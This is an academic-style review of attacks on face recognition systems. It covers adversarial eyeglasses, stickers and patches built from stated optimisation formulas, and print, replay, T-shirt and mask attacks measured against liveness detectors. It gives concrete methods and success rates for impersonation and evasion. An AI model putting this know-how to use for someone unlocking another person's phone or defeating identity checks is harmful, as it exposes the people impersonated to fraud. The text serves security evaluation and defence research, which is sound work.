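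Placement causes further trouble. People rarely manage to paste a sticker exactly where the design puts it, as *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) points out. Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, add that the sticker bends on the skin and the face beneath it changes expression. The attacker also can't repaint the wall behind them, so the pattern has to stay within a limited area. Wang and colleagues write the resulting image as

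x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p

where x is a photograph of the attacker, p is the pattern, and M is 1 for pixels that the marking covers and 0 for all others. Inside the covered area, the pattern replaces the face completely. Outside it, nothing changes. The standard frames in the 2016 eyeglass study covered about 6.5 per cent of the aligned image.

### The eyeglass objective

Sharif and colleagues turned these constraints into a single formula. To impersonate a target t, the attacker looks for the frame colours r that minimise

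Σ loss(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

where the sum runs over every photograph x in a set X of pictures of the attacker. The "+" in x + r is shorthand for replacing the pixels under the frames, as the same researchers explain in a later paper, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019).

**Loss towards the target.** The networks in the 2016 study recognised a fixed list of people and produced one output per person. If f_c is the output for person c, the loss in its standard form is

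loss = −log( e^(f_t) / Σ e^(f_c) )

where the sum runs over everyone on the list. The fraction is the target's share of the total, and the loss falls towards zero as that share approaches 1. Suppose the list has three people, and a photograph of the attacker without the glasses gives outputs of 3 for the attacker, 1 for the target and 0 for the third person. The target's share is 0.11 and the loss is 2.17. If the glasses change the outputs to 1, 4 and 0, the share rises to 0.94 and the loss falls to 0.07.

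The formula includes a target identity because an intruder gains nothing if the system merely misidentifies them, as *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) notes. To evade recognition, the attacker instead maximises the loss for their own identity.

The pattern has to work on more than one picture, so Sharif and colleagues photographed each attacker 30 to 50 times with slight changes of pose and looked for one pattern that lowered the total loss over the set. They also shifted and rotated the eyeglass frames slightly at random during the computation, since glasses move on the nose.

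**Smoothness.** TV stands for total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(r) = Σ √( (r_{i,j} − r_{i+1,j})² + (r_{i,j} − r_{i,j+1})² )

A pixel that differs from the one below by 0.3 and from the one to the right by 0.4 adds 0.5 to the penalty, while a pixel in a patch of solid colour adds nothing. Cameras are unlikely to capture abrupt differences between adjacent pixels accurately, so an attack that relies on them may fail. Smooth patterns also look more like ordinary glasses.

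**Printability.** The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the printer can't reproduce. For each pixel of the pattern, it multiplies together the distances between that pixel's colour p̂ and every colour p in a set P of printable colours:

NPS(p̂) = Π |p̂ − p|

If the colour is in the set, one of the distances is zero, so the product is zero. The pattern's score is the sum of these products over its pixels. This penalty may matter less than the others. Komkov and Petiushko (2019) left the penalty out when they designed a hat sticker in *AdvHat*, because it made no difference in their experiments.

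The constants κ₁ and κ₂ determine how heavily roughness and unprintable colours are penalised. If they are too low, the pattern may work on the computer but fail when printed. Raising them too far will make the pattern smooth and printable, but it may no longer change whom the system recognises.

The software starts with frames of one solid colour and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that lowers the total. In 2016, a run of 300 steps took about 4.4 hours on a laptop, and printing a pair of frames cost about $0.22. This was a white-box attack because computing the gradient required full knowledge of the network.

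### Changes of pose, light and distance

In the 2016 photographs, the attackers stood at a fixed distance in a room with no exterior windows and kept a neutral expression. A pattern that works under those conditions may fail on a street or in a dim hallway.

The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, a method that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced for objects in general. At each step, the software draws random viewpoints, distances, lighting and camera noise, simulates how the pattern would look under each, and improves the average result. For a face, the attacker minimises

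average over t in T of loss( t(x′), target )

where T is the range of conditions and t is one condition drawn from it.

In an invented example, pattern A raises the stranger's score by 0.40 when the face is straight and by 0.10 when it is turned, while pattern B raises it by 0.32 in both poses. An attacker who optimised for a single straight photograph would choose A, which scores 0.45 straight but only 0.15 turned. An attacker who optimised for the average across both poses would choose B, which has a mean gain of 0.32 against A's 0.25 and passes in both poses with a score of 0.37. But a good average doesn't guarantee success in every pose, since a pattern with gains of 0.60 straight and 0.10 turned would have a better average than B and still fail whenever the face turned.

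Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 3D-printed objects. A general image classifier labelled their turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from many viewpoints, and their baseball an espresso in 59 of 100. The experiment shows that one pattern can survive large changes of view, but the objects were rigid, whereas a face changes shape when a person smiles or talks, and the classifier wasn't comparing faces. Athalye and colleagues also found that making a pattern work in a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object. An attacker who wants a marking to work in any light and pose may therefore need a more visible one.

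Later work on faces simulated more of the process. Zheng and colleagues photographed attackers with different expressions, modelled how a sticker bends, and trained a small network to predict how each colour would look after printing and photographing. They initially gave more weight to the conditions in which the sticker came closest to working, then gradually brought in the harder ones. In their 2019 paper, Sharif and colleagues extended the eyeglass attack to changes in lighting. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes expectation over transformation as the standard way to design physical attacks, but notes that methods designed for digital images remain hard to transfer to physical objects.

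### From a list of names to a match score

A phone doesn't choose its owner from a list of celebrities. It compares two vectors, so the eyeglass loss has to change. Zheng and colleagues replace it with

loss = (1 − cos( f(x′), f(y) )) / 2

where f turns an image into a vector and y is a photograph of the target. In the toy case, raising the match score from 0.05 to 0.45 lowers this loss from 0.475 to 0.275. They average it over the simulated conditions and keep the smoothness penalty. Komkov and Petiushko's hat is for evasion, so they minimise the cosine between the attacker's image and the attacker's own reference.

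The 2016 study's physical tests used networks that recognised at most 143 people, and Zheng and colleagues report that the study's method fails against newer networks trained on tens of thousands of people. An attacker whom a network picks out as the most likely match from a short list may still not reach a fixed match score against one person.

The score needed for a match depends on the false match rate the operator allows. Komkov and Petiushko give thresholds from 0.328 to 0.823 for one ArcFace model. The system would accept the marked stranger, who scores 0.45, at the lowest threshold and reject them at the highest. Raising the threshold does more against markings than against photographs. At 0.50, for example, the system would reject the marked stranger but still accept the print, which scores 0.65. The attacker could then aim for a higher score, but would need a larger or brighter marking.

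The attacker must also find out which changes raise the score. Developers usually keep their models' internals private, as Kilany and Mahfouz note. In a black-box attack, the attacker works without knowing these internals. The attacker either queries the target system with many images and watches the results, or computes the pattern on a different model and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a patch for evasion that starts blank and grows by adding blurred spots, using only queries. A locked phone provides little feedback for this because it normally returns only a yes or no and soon stops accepting attempts.

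### Comparing a photograph with a marked face

The system accepts a face only if it passes both the match and the liveness check, so a method that produces a weak match can still be the better option for an attacker. The rates in this table are invented.

| What the attacker presents | Matches the target | Passes the liveness check | Gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph of the target | 95% | 2% | 1.9% |
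| The attacker's own face with a marking | 20% | 98% | 19.6% |

The last column multiplies the other two, giving 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 for the photograph and 0.20 × 0.98 = 0.196 for the marked face. The marked face is about ten times as successful, even though it matches much less often. If a weaker liveness check passed more than about 21 per cent of photographs, the photograph would be the better choice.

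Multiplying assumes that the two results are independent, meaning that attempts that match are as likely to pass the liveness check as attempts that don't. With these rates, the assumption makes little difference. Only 2 per cent of the marked faces fail the liveness check, so even if all of them matched, 18 per cent would still get in. For photographs, the success rate can't exceed 2 per cent.

Taking the two rates from different tests would be a more serious mistake. Suppose the 20 per cent came from large, bright glasses and the 98 per cent from people with nothing on their faces. If the liveness check passed only 30 per cent of people in those glasses, the success rate would be about 6 per cent. That is still three times the photograph's rate, but far below 19.6 per cent. To measure the combined rate, testers have to present the same marked faces to a complete system.

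An average match rate can also hide differences between people. A rate of 20 per cent could mean that every attacker succeeds on one try in five, or that one attacker in five always succeeds and the rest never do. Sharif and colleagues found large differences between attacker-target pairs, so repeated attempts may help some attackers much more than others.

### From photo attacks to a general requirement

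Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that liveness checks can largely stop photographs and masks. They present their glasses as a new type of attack and conclude that developers should adopt only machine learning algorithms that are robust against evasion, by which they mean deliberate deception of any kind. A fuller argument for such a requirement, starting from photo attacks, might run as follows:

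1. A face recognition system can be accurate with honest users and still accept a photograph of one of them, so ordinary accuracy is no evidence of security against attackers.
2. A liveness check that stops photographs establishes only that a live person is present.
3. A live person can wear a marking that makes the system accept them as the target.
4. Once liveness checks stop photographs, some attackers will use markings instead.
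5. A system that protects something valuable should withstand attacks that work and that attackers are likely to use.
6. Therefore, face recognition should have to withstand physical manipulation in general.

The claims about accuracy and liveness follow from how the systems work. Experiments can test whether markings succeed, but whether attackers will adopt them is a prediction about behaviour. Even if all five premises are true, they support only a requirement to withstand workable and likely attacks. The conclusion goes too far because "physical manipulation in general" also covers materials and methods that nobody has tried. Gilmer and colleagues note that the best defences against one narrow class of image changes seemed not to carry over to other kinds of attack. A requirement would therefore need to name the manipulations it covers so that a tester could check them.

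### A correct match and a false one

One objection is that photographs and markings exploit different faults. The matcher correctly identifies the user's face in a photograph but misidentifies a marked stranger.

A face recognition system can be vulnerable to photographs without being vulnerable to markings on a live face, and vice versa. A system with no liveness check would accept any good photograph of an enrolled user, even if no marking could fool its matcher. A system that detects every copy but has a fragile matcher might still accept a stranger with markings on their face. A long record of successful photo attacks therefore can't show that matchers are vulnerable to markings.

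Gilmer and colleagues' framework has trouble with photographs for the same reason. It assumes that an attacker succeeds by making the model assign the wrong label, but a photograph of the phone's owner gets the right label and still opens the phone. If an attacker has an easier method that needs no labelling error, Gilmer and colleagues take this as a sign that the framework may be missing something important about the system's security.

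A defender of the argument could reply that the system makes the same mistake in both cases by letting in the wrong person. The ISO/IEC definition of a presentation attack also covers both. This is a good reason to include markings in security tests, but it doesn't show that the two attacks work equally well. The record of photo attacks supports the first premise, that ordinary accuracy is no evidence of security, but the third premise needs support from experiments on people wearing markings.

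### Easier ways in

Gilmer and colleagues raise a different objection to the prediction that attackers will turn to markings. They question whether a motivated attacker would choose an adversarial example over a method that needs no machine learning. For example, someone who wanted a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could knock the sign over. They expect an attacker at a checkpoint with a human guard to choose a high-quality prosthetic disguise, which could fool both the guard and the software, over glasses that fool only the software.

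A phone has no guard, so the attacker can show the camera anything, including a realistic mask, and the disguise loses that advantage. Injection may be even easier in some settings. An attacker opening a bank account on their own phone may be able to inject a video of the target, whose real face will match without any computed pattern. On a stolen, locked phone or at a border gate, the attacker has much less control over the software, so injection is harder and a marking is more attractive by comparison.

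Research on network intrusion, where software looks for signs of hacking in network traffic, gives the objection some indirect support. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites a collaboration between academic and industry researchers who couldn't identify any real attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for intrusion attacks and argues that simple changes requiring no knowledge of the model are more practical. Neither paper is direct evidence about faces, where an attacker can practise on public recognition networks, and some attacks may have gone unidentified, but laboratory success alone can't show that criminals will use a method.

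The objection mainly affects which attack to defend against first. A matcher that resists markings does not stop injected video of the real target, so a bank that faces mostly injection should address that first. If the bank succeeds, markings may become more attractive to attackers, just as a good liveness check makes markings more attractive than photographs.

Robustness is also less worthwhile if it makes the system worse for honest users. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of image classifiers in which one hardened model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. Attacks on a phone that its owner unlocks dozens of times a day would be far rarer than that. But the comparison counts every error equally, and letting a stranger into someone's bank account does more harm than making the owner try again. If one successful attack did as much harm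 as 100 false rejections, the same trade-off would be worthwhile once attacks made up about 0.08 per cent of attempts, or one in 1,300.

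## Laboratory experiments with printed and replayed faces

Researchers can easily test in a laboratory whether a matcher that is accurate with honest users also accepts photographs of them. They leave out the liveness check, enrol a group of volunteers, and set a threshold between the scores of genuine attempts and those of strangers. Next, they confirm on a second group that the matcher is accurate at that threshold. Finally, they run photographs and videos of each enrolled person through the matcher at the same threshold and measure the share it accepts as that person. Because there is no liveness check, this share is also the IAPAR of the whole system.

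### Matchers without a liveness check

The early results came from an older kind of matcher, which divides the face into small blocks and models them statistically. Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel (2012), in *On the Effectiveness of Local Binary Patterns in Face Anti-spoofing*, found that such a matcher accepted about 82 per cent of prints and replays. Hadid (2014), in *Face Biometrics under Spoofing Attacks*, tested one on the same recordings. It separated users from strangers perfectly, but at a threshold that rejected only 0.1 per cent of genuine attempts, it accepted more than 80 per cent of the attacks. The two results provide little more evidence than one would, because both studies used recordings and a type of matcher from the same Swiss laboratory, the Idiap Research Institute.

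In *Deeply Vulnerable*, Mohammadi, Bhattacharjee and Marcel (2017) tested a wider range of systems: three neural networks, a commercial product from Rank One Computing, and an older statistical method called inter-session variability modelling (ISV). They used prints and replays from three datasets. The table gives their pooled results at a strict threshold, set to allow a false match rate of 0.1 per cent.

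| Matcher | Genuine attempts rejected | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (neural network) | 0.5% | 99.8% |
| LightCNN (neural network) | 1.7% | 99.6% |
| VGG-Face (neural network) | 3.8% | 92.7% |
| Rank One product | 6.7% | 84.5% |
| ISV | 45.0% | 36.1% |

On the separate datasets, and at a second, generally looser threshold, the neural networks accepted 90.7 to 100 per cent of attacks. Only ISV stopped most attacks, but at that setting it also rejected nearly half of the genuine attempts. When Mohammadi and colleagues loosened its threshold until it rejected 4.7 per cent of genuine attempts, it accepted 94.4 per cent of attacks.

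These matchers are now old and their exact figures are out of date, but the general finding has held up. In *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems*, Ibsen, Ide and colleagues (2026) reviewed three studies of prints and replays and found reported IAPARs above 90 per cent with few exceptions. They single out ISV as an exception but discount it because it rejects so many genuine users.

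Their review also suggests that a photograph can fool a matcher more easily than an expensive mask can. In one study of custom silicone masks of eight people, two commercial matchers accepted at most 28.2 per cent of the masks at a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, and rejected them at a rate of 0.01 per cent. Photographs are probably more effective because they record the target's face directly, while a mask maker has to reproduce it.

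The Idiap recordings favour the attacker because the researchers photographed cooperative volunteers at high resolution, in the same room and light as the volunteers' genuine attempts. A holiday picture from social media may show another pose or expression and match less well. The figures near 99 per cent therefore apply only to good photographs.

### Why better matchers accept more photographs

In the table, the matchers that rejected the fewest genuine users accepted the most attacks. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, this is because neural networks tolerate differences between images of the same person, and so also tolerate the slight dullness of a print.

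The position of the threshold adds to the effect. Suppose a weak matcher gives a live user scores from 0.30 to 0.60, depending on the light, and a print loses 0.07. At a threshold of 0.35, many prints fail, but the live user sometimes fails too in poor light. A strong matcher might give the same user 0.65 to 0.80. These scores are all far above 0.35, so a print that loses 0.07 still scores at least 0.58 and passes.

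The pattern is not exact. At the looser threshold, ISV was less accurate than the Rank One product but accepted 94.4 per cent of attacks, compared with 87.8 per cent for Rank One. Rank One's software failed to process some images at all. Mohammadi and colleagues suspect that it filters out poor pictures, which would remove some attacks along with some genuine attempts, but they couldn't check because the software is proprietary. The study tested only five matchers, so it supports only a general tendency.

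The attacker's equipment matters too. In the newest of the three datasets, VGG-Face accepted 91 per cent of the prints and 99.7 per cent of the replays. Mohammadi and colleagues link the replays' high success to the better screen, which was more recent than those used for the older datasets.

### How researchers made Replay-Attack

Testing a liveness check requires recordings of genuine users and attacks. Most researchers use public datasets, which let them compare results. An early one, NUAA (2010), contained only still images of 15 people, so it could not be used to test checks that look for movement. Print-Attack, which Idiap researchers introduced in 2011, had videos of printed photographs of 50 people and a fixed division into training, development and test data. A year later, Replay-Attack added attacks using phone and tablet screens.

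According to the Idiap Research Institute's page on *Replay-Attack* (2012), each of the 50 volunteers sat in front of a MacBook, whose webcam recorded at 320 by 240 pixels under two conditions. In the "controlled" condition, the office light was on, the blinds were down and the background was plain. In the "adverse" condition, daylight came in and the background was more complex.

The researchers then took photographs and videos of each volunteer and showed them to the same webcam. For each person, they made four attacks with an iPhone 3GS, four with a first-generation iPad and two with A4 colour prints. They recorded each attack twice, once with the attacker holding the device or paper and once with it on a stand, which gave 20 attack videos per person, or 1,000 in all. With 200 genuine attempts and 100 enrolment videos, the dataset has 1,300 clips.

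| Part | People | Genuine clips | Attack clips | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 15 | 60 | 300 | Fit the detector |
| Development | 15 | 60 | 300 | Choose the threshold |
| Test | 20 | 80 | 400 | Measure the errors |
| Enrolment | All 50 | 100 | 0 | Check that the attacks fool a matcher |

Nobody in the test part appears in the training or development parts, so a detector can't do well by memorising faces. But all three parts use the same models of laptop, printer, phone and tablet, and the same two lighting conditions.

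Later datasets vary more. OULU-NPU (2017) has 4,950 videos of 55 people, recorded on six phones in three sessions, with two printers and two displays used for the attacks. SiW-Mv2 (2022) covers 14 kinds of attack, including silicone masks and objects that cover only part of the face.

### Near-zero errors within one dataset

Most of these studies report the half total error rate (HTER), the average of the share of attacks the check misses and the share of genuine users it rejects. A check that misses 10 per cent of attacks and rejects 2 per cent of genuine users has an HTER of 6 per cent, while random guessing gives 50 per cent.

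In 2012, Chingovska and colleagues got a half total error rate (HTER) of about 15 per cent on Replay-Attack with local binary patterns, the hand-written texture formula. *Face Presentation Attack Detection via Content-Adaptive Spatial Operators* (Khan, 2026) lists eight methods that have since reached 0.00 per cent on this dataset, including Khan's own small network for phones. On OULU-NPU, that network missed no attacks and rejected 0.83 per cent of genuine presentations. On the more varied SiW-Mv2, its HTER was 3.11 per cent.

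A zero error rate on Replay-Attack is weaker evidence than it looks. If a check detects all 400 attacks in a test and the attacks are independent, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/400, or 0.75 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. These attacks show only 20 people, so they aren't independent and the uncertainty is larger. Khan takes the perfect score as a sign of strong generalisation under controlled conditions, but only the people differ between the training and test sets, so the result doesn't measure how the network would perform with another printer or camera.

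### Testing on an unfamiliar dataset

A harder test is to train on some datasets and measure the errors on another. Researchers usually use four datasets: Replay-Attack, OULU-NPU, CASIA-FASD and MSU-MFSD. They train on three, test on the fourth, repeat this until each has served as the test, and average the four HTERs. CASIA-FASD includes bent prints and prints with eyeholes, and the public version of MSU-MFSD shows 35 people.

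*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 methods, whose average errors range from 1.33 to 15.67 per cent. The best, I-FAS, combines an image network with a language model and has about 3.1 billion parameters, roughly 35 times as many as Feng and colleagues' own network, which averaged 7.63 per cent. *DBCF* (2026) and *DIME* (2026), published in the following months, report similar errors of 3.71 and 5.43 per cent. *DINOFAS* (Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports 9.09 per cent, slightly better than the 9.67 per cent it lists for FoundPAD, a network from 2025.

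The averages combine very different error rates. Ibrahim and colleagues' 2026 network, which was not trained on Replay-Attack, had an error of 17.25 per cent on that dataset but only 3.75 per cent on MSU-MFSD. Eight methods that were trained on Replay-Attack had zero error on it, and the simple texture formula of 2012, also trained on it, did slightly better than the network.

The amount and kind of training data also affect error rates. The ten methods in Feng and colleagues' comparison had errors between 8.29 and 31.89 per cent on CASIA-FASD when trained on only Replay-Attack and MSU-MFSD. The error of one method, SSAN-R, rose from 10 per cent with three training datasets to 30 per cent with two. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained their network entirely on synthetic data, which avoids the privacy problems of collecting real faces, and its average error on the four real datasets was 21.41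 per cent.

Some of these results understate the error because of how the researchers set the threshold. Suppose a detector gives genuine faces liveness scores of about 0.8 and attacks about 0.2, so the developer sets the threshold at 0.5. A new camera lowers the scores to about 0.4 and 0.1. Every genuine face still scores above every attack, but the system now rejects all genuine users as well as all attacks, so the HTER is (0 + 100)/2 = 50 per cent. A researcher who looked at the new scores first would choose a threshold of 0.25 and report an error of zero.

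Feng and colleagues set their own network's threshold on the test data, which a developer can't do before releasing a product. *DIME* sets its thresholds using only data held back from the training datasets, so the 5.43 per cent is a more realistic estimate.

Repeated use of the same four datasets also creates a risk that researchers will keep designs that happen to suit them. Ibrahim and colleagues compared versions of their network on these datasets. Removing or moving any one of several parts raised the average error from 9.09 per cent to between 12 and 14 per cent, yet a plain version with none of their additions had an error of 10.85 per cent. The full network's advantage over its close variants may partly reflect a good fit to these particular tests.

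### Cues from cameras, printers and backgrounds

The usual explanation for the gap is that a detector learns whatever separates the genuine clips from the attacks in its training data, whether or not the difference has anything to do with the face being live. Every print in Replay-Attack came from one model of laser printer. A detector could get a perfect score by recognising that printer's dots, the glare of an iPad or the outline of a stand, then fail when an attacker used something else. *DIME* gives this explanation, noting that detectors may exploit traces of the recording process that are absent when a system is in use. *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) relies on unfamiliar datasets because a shortcut works as well as a sound cue on familiar ones.

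Khan's experiments with image size give some indirect support. On ROSE-Youtu, another dataset of prints, replays and paper masks, shrinking the images from 256 to 64 pixels across raised the network's error from 0.82 to 7.70 per cent. The network evidently relies heavily on fine detail, which changes most from one camera or printer to the next. It takes the central square of each frame instead of a tight crop of the face, so it can also use the surroundings.

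More direct evidence comes from heat maps, which estimate which parts of an image most influenced a network's decision. In *Explainable Face Presentation Attack Detection via Ensemble-CAM*, Shadman, Murshed and Hussain (2025) made heat maps for a detector that missed 12.4 per cent of attacks. For one live face, two of the three most influential regions were entirely outside the face. For an attack that the detector wrongly accepted, the most influential regions included one side of the body.

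These are only a few examples, and heat maps are imprecise. Shadman and colleagues tested their maps by covering everything except the highlighted tenth of each image. The detector changed its decision in 15.9 per cent of cases, compared with 26.9 per cent when they kept a random region of the same size. The maps are therefore only moderately better than chance at finding what the detector needs.

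OULU-NPU allows a cleaner test because its design lets researchers hold back one factor at a time. Ibrahim and colleagues trained and tested their network on this dataset under each of its standard conditions. The error below is the average of APCER and BPCER.

| What was new in the test | Average error |
|---|---|
| Lighting and background | 1.67% |
| Printers and displays | 1.87% |
| Camera | 0.17% |
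| All three | 2.92% |

The same network, trained on the other three datasets instead, had an error of 7.77 per cent on OULU-NPU. New equipment within one collection therefore explains only part of the gap. The six phones in OULU-NPU were of similar age, and the same team recorded everything to one plan, whereas separate datasets also differ in resolution, video compression, distance to the camera and the people recorded. Cameras, printers and backgrounds are a plausible explanation, but nobody has shown how much each contributes.

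Even the oldest and simplest attack is harder to detect when the training data has no examples of it. Ibrahim and colleagues trained a detector on 13 of the 14 types of attack in the SiW-Mv2 dataset and tested it on the type left out. The average error was 4.31 per cent, but 5.93 per cent for replays and 9.88 per cent for prints.

### Faces on T-shirts

Ibsen and colleagues studied an attack missing from most detectors' training data. An attacker wears a T-shirt printed with the target's face and shows it to an unattended border gate, perhaps by opening a jacket. The dataset has 100 shirts printed with synthetic faces, worn by eight people. At least two people wore each shirt, each in eight poses, which gave 1,608 attack presentations. For comparison, 19 people made 152 genuine presentations. A single camera recorded everything in a bright room against a white wall.

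The attack can work only if the software first finds the face on the shirt. Three common face detectors did so in more than 99 per cent of cases on average, but they usually found the wearer's own face too. When the wearers covered their faces with their hands, the detectors found the real face only 7.6 per cent of the time. A guard would easily notice someone doing this, so the attack suits places with little or no supervision.

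Two face recognition systems accepted about 99 per cent of the shirts. This figure applies if the attacker knows the reference image, for instance from a stolen identity document. A shirt with a different photograph of the target might match less often.

The researchers also cite a test of five existing detection methods. The best had an equal error rate of about 12.5 per cent, meaning that when set to make both errors equally often, it missed about one shirt in eight and rejected the same share of genuine users. Since nearly every shirt matched, a system with this detector would accept about 12 per cent of the attacks.

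Ibsen and colleagues then designed a check specifically for this attack. It measures how far the lowest face in the picture is below the top of the person's body, a distance that is large when the face is on the chest. The check separated all the shirts from all the genuine users, but the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could defeat it by pulling the shirt up in front of their own face. The result also shows that an attack is much easier to detect after someone has described it.

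### Nylon face masks

*Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) used 28 masks bought from a seller on Etsy. Each mask is a nylon hood with a face on it, and it stretches to fit the wearer's head. Over three months, 25 people wore the masks on the face and on the back of the head, and the researchers also put them on mannequins. They used an iPhone 11 Pro to record 51,218 attack images and 3,760 images of 100 genuine users.

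The researchers then tested five published detectors that had not been trained on nylon masks. They averaged the results from four pretrained versions of each detector, each trained on a different combination of older datasets. For four of the five detectors, the table compares these results with the average errors on the standard four-dataset test, as listed by Feng and colleagues or Ibrahim and colleagues.

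| Detector | Four standard datasets (HTER) | Nylon mask on the face (equal error rate) | Nylon mask on the back of the head (equal error rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP | 3.01% | 9.07% | 5.89% |
| GAC-FAS | 6.52% | 17.41% | 28.40% |
| CF-PAD | 11.57% | 1.95% | 6.28% |
| LMFD | 13.47% | 12.57% | 9.19% |

The columns use slightly different measures and training data, so small differences mean little, but the change in ranking is too large to dismiss. CF-PAD was third of the four on the standard datasets and by far the best on masks worn on the face, while GAC-FAS fell from second to last. A method that does well on unfamiliar prints and replays evidently won't necessarily do well on an unfamiliar material.

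GAC-FAS was also very unstable. Its error on masks worn on the face had a standard deviation of 20.82 percentage points across the four versions, which was larger than its average error. Depending on the training data, it may work well or hardly at all, and a developer who trained it only once wouldn't know which.

Manasa and colleagues' figures cover only detection. A real attack would also have to match the target, and the image on a nylon mask stretches with the wearer's head.

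### What small, staged datasets cannot show

The people who record attacks for a dataset usually don't know how a detector will respond. They hold up the tablet for about ten seconds, then record the next clip. A real attacker whose first attempt fails can tilt the tablet, dim the screen or print a better picture, then try again. A low miss rate on recorded attacks may therefore underestimate the risk from a persistent attacker.

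The genuine recordings are just as artificial. Manasa and colleagues asked their volunteers to take off glasses and other accessories. In Replay-Attack, everyone sat in front of the same model of laptop in one of two kinds of light. The rate at which a check rejects these volunteers is a poor guide to how often it would reject people who unlock a phone in the street, in the dark or in thick-framed glasses.

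Small groups can also create new shortcuts for detectors. All of Manasa and colleagues' genuine volunteers were Asian, while the masks showed Caucasian, Asian and African faces, and 26 of the 28 masks were of men. This imbalance couldn't affect what the five detectors learned, since none of them trained on the new images. But a detector trained on them might learn to treat a Caucasian or African face as a sign of an attack, which would raise its score on a test from the same dataset.

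The datasets also don't show how common attacks are. Replay-Attack contains five attack clips for every genuine attempt because its makers wanted enough examples of each kind, and the HTER gives both types of error equal weight. An operator needs to know how often people try each attack in practice and how serious each error is, and staged recordings can't show either.

Most of the detectors in these studies also work from ordinary colour images, so we can't infer from their errors whether a phone that measures depth or infrared reflection would do better or worse. A T-shirt has some three-dimensional shape, and Ibsen and colleagues point out that a hand or an object underneath could give it more.

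The narrow range of attacks matters most to the case for wider robustness. *Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) describes the four standard datasets as relatively constrained, consisting mainly of conventional prints and replays. In all four, the live faces are those of genuine users and the attacks are copies, so even a detector with a perfect score on every dataset would be untested on a live stranger wearing patterned glasses.

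## Laboratory experiments with glasses, stickers, make-up and projected light

Most experiments with adversarial markings test the matcher without the liveness check. In a digital test, software adds the pattern to existing photographs, while in a physical test someone wears it in front of a camera. Digital tests can easily cover hundreds of faces, but they leave out the effects of printing, skin and lighting, so only physical results apply directly to a person standing at a door or holding a stolen phone.

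The attacker's aim matters as well, because only impersonation would unlock someone else's phone, and several of the newest studies tested only evasion.

### Printed eyeglasses

In their 2016 eyeglass study, Sharif and colleagues attacked two networks they had trained, one to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Three of the researchers wore the glasses. Glasses added to digital photographs by software fooled both networks every time, for both evasion and impersonation.

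Evasion with printed glasses succeeded in 80 to 100 per cent of images. One wearer could evade the smaller network only with larger frames. The researchers suspect that the network associated glasses with him because he was the only person wearing them in its training photographs.

Impersonation was less reliable. Of six attacker-target pairs, four succeeded in 88 to 100 per cent of images and two in about 16 per cent. When a match required the target's probability to be at least 0.85 or 0.90, depending on the network, two pairs still succeeded in every image, two fell to 75 and 48 per cent, and the two weak pairs fell to zero.

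Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial recognition service, without knowing its internals. All four impersonations succeeded, and the average number of queries ranged from 25 to 134 depending on the attacker and target. But this test was purely digital, and the researchers had set up the service to recognise just ten people. The service also returned confidence scores for its three best guesses, which a locked phone would not do.

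In their 2019 study, Sharif and colleagues trained a second network to generate the patterns, using pictures of real frames to make the glasses look less suspicious. In an online survey, 301 participants took 47 per cent of these patterns for real designs, compared with 61 per cent of the real ones. The same three researchers wore the glasses and attacked four networks, again with full access to them. In digital tests, evasion always worked and impersonation worked in 88 to 100 per cent of attempts.

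In the main physical test, the wearers moved their heads up, down and sideways in front of a video camera. On average, evasion succeeded in 97 per cent of frames and impersonation in 68 per cent. In the same test, the 2016 method's rates were 67 per cent for evasion and 31 per cent for impersonation. Its impersonation rate had averaged 68 per cent in the original study, and the wider head movements and different networks probably explain the drop.

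The 68 per cent average for the newer glasses overstates their success because it excludes abandoned targets. When an impersonation failed, the researchers picked another target at random, and in one case they needed four. They tried 22 targets to get 12 successes, one of which fooled the network in only 3 per cent of frames. If the ten abandoned targets count as zero, the average falls to about 37 per cent. In four of the twelve successes, no frame reached the confidence threshold.

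### Stickers and forehead patches

Komkov and Petiushko designed their hat sticker for evasion, with full access to an ArcFace network. Later researchers have tried to do without such access. One method, Adversarial Sticker, uses everyday stickers and searches for the position and angle that most disturb the match. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* compares evasion attacks and lists a 76.3 per cent success rate for this method against FaceNet.

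The same paper describes a grey forehead patch, also for evasion. A single design is meant to work for every wearer. The researchers designed it with about 10,000 queries to ArcFace, using only the match scores, and then tried it on other networks. They tested it digitally on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection of photographs of 5,749 people, with two simple alternatives as controls.

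| What covered the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| Computed patch | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

The computed pattern produced almost the whole effect against ArcFace, but against FaceNet a picture of someone else's forehead was enough to produce most of it. The high rate on FaceNet therefore partly reflects how poorly this 2015 network recognizes faces when the forehead is covered or altered.

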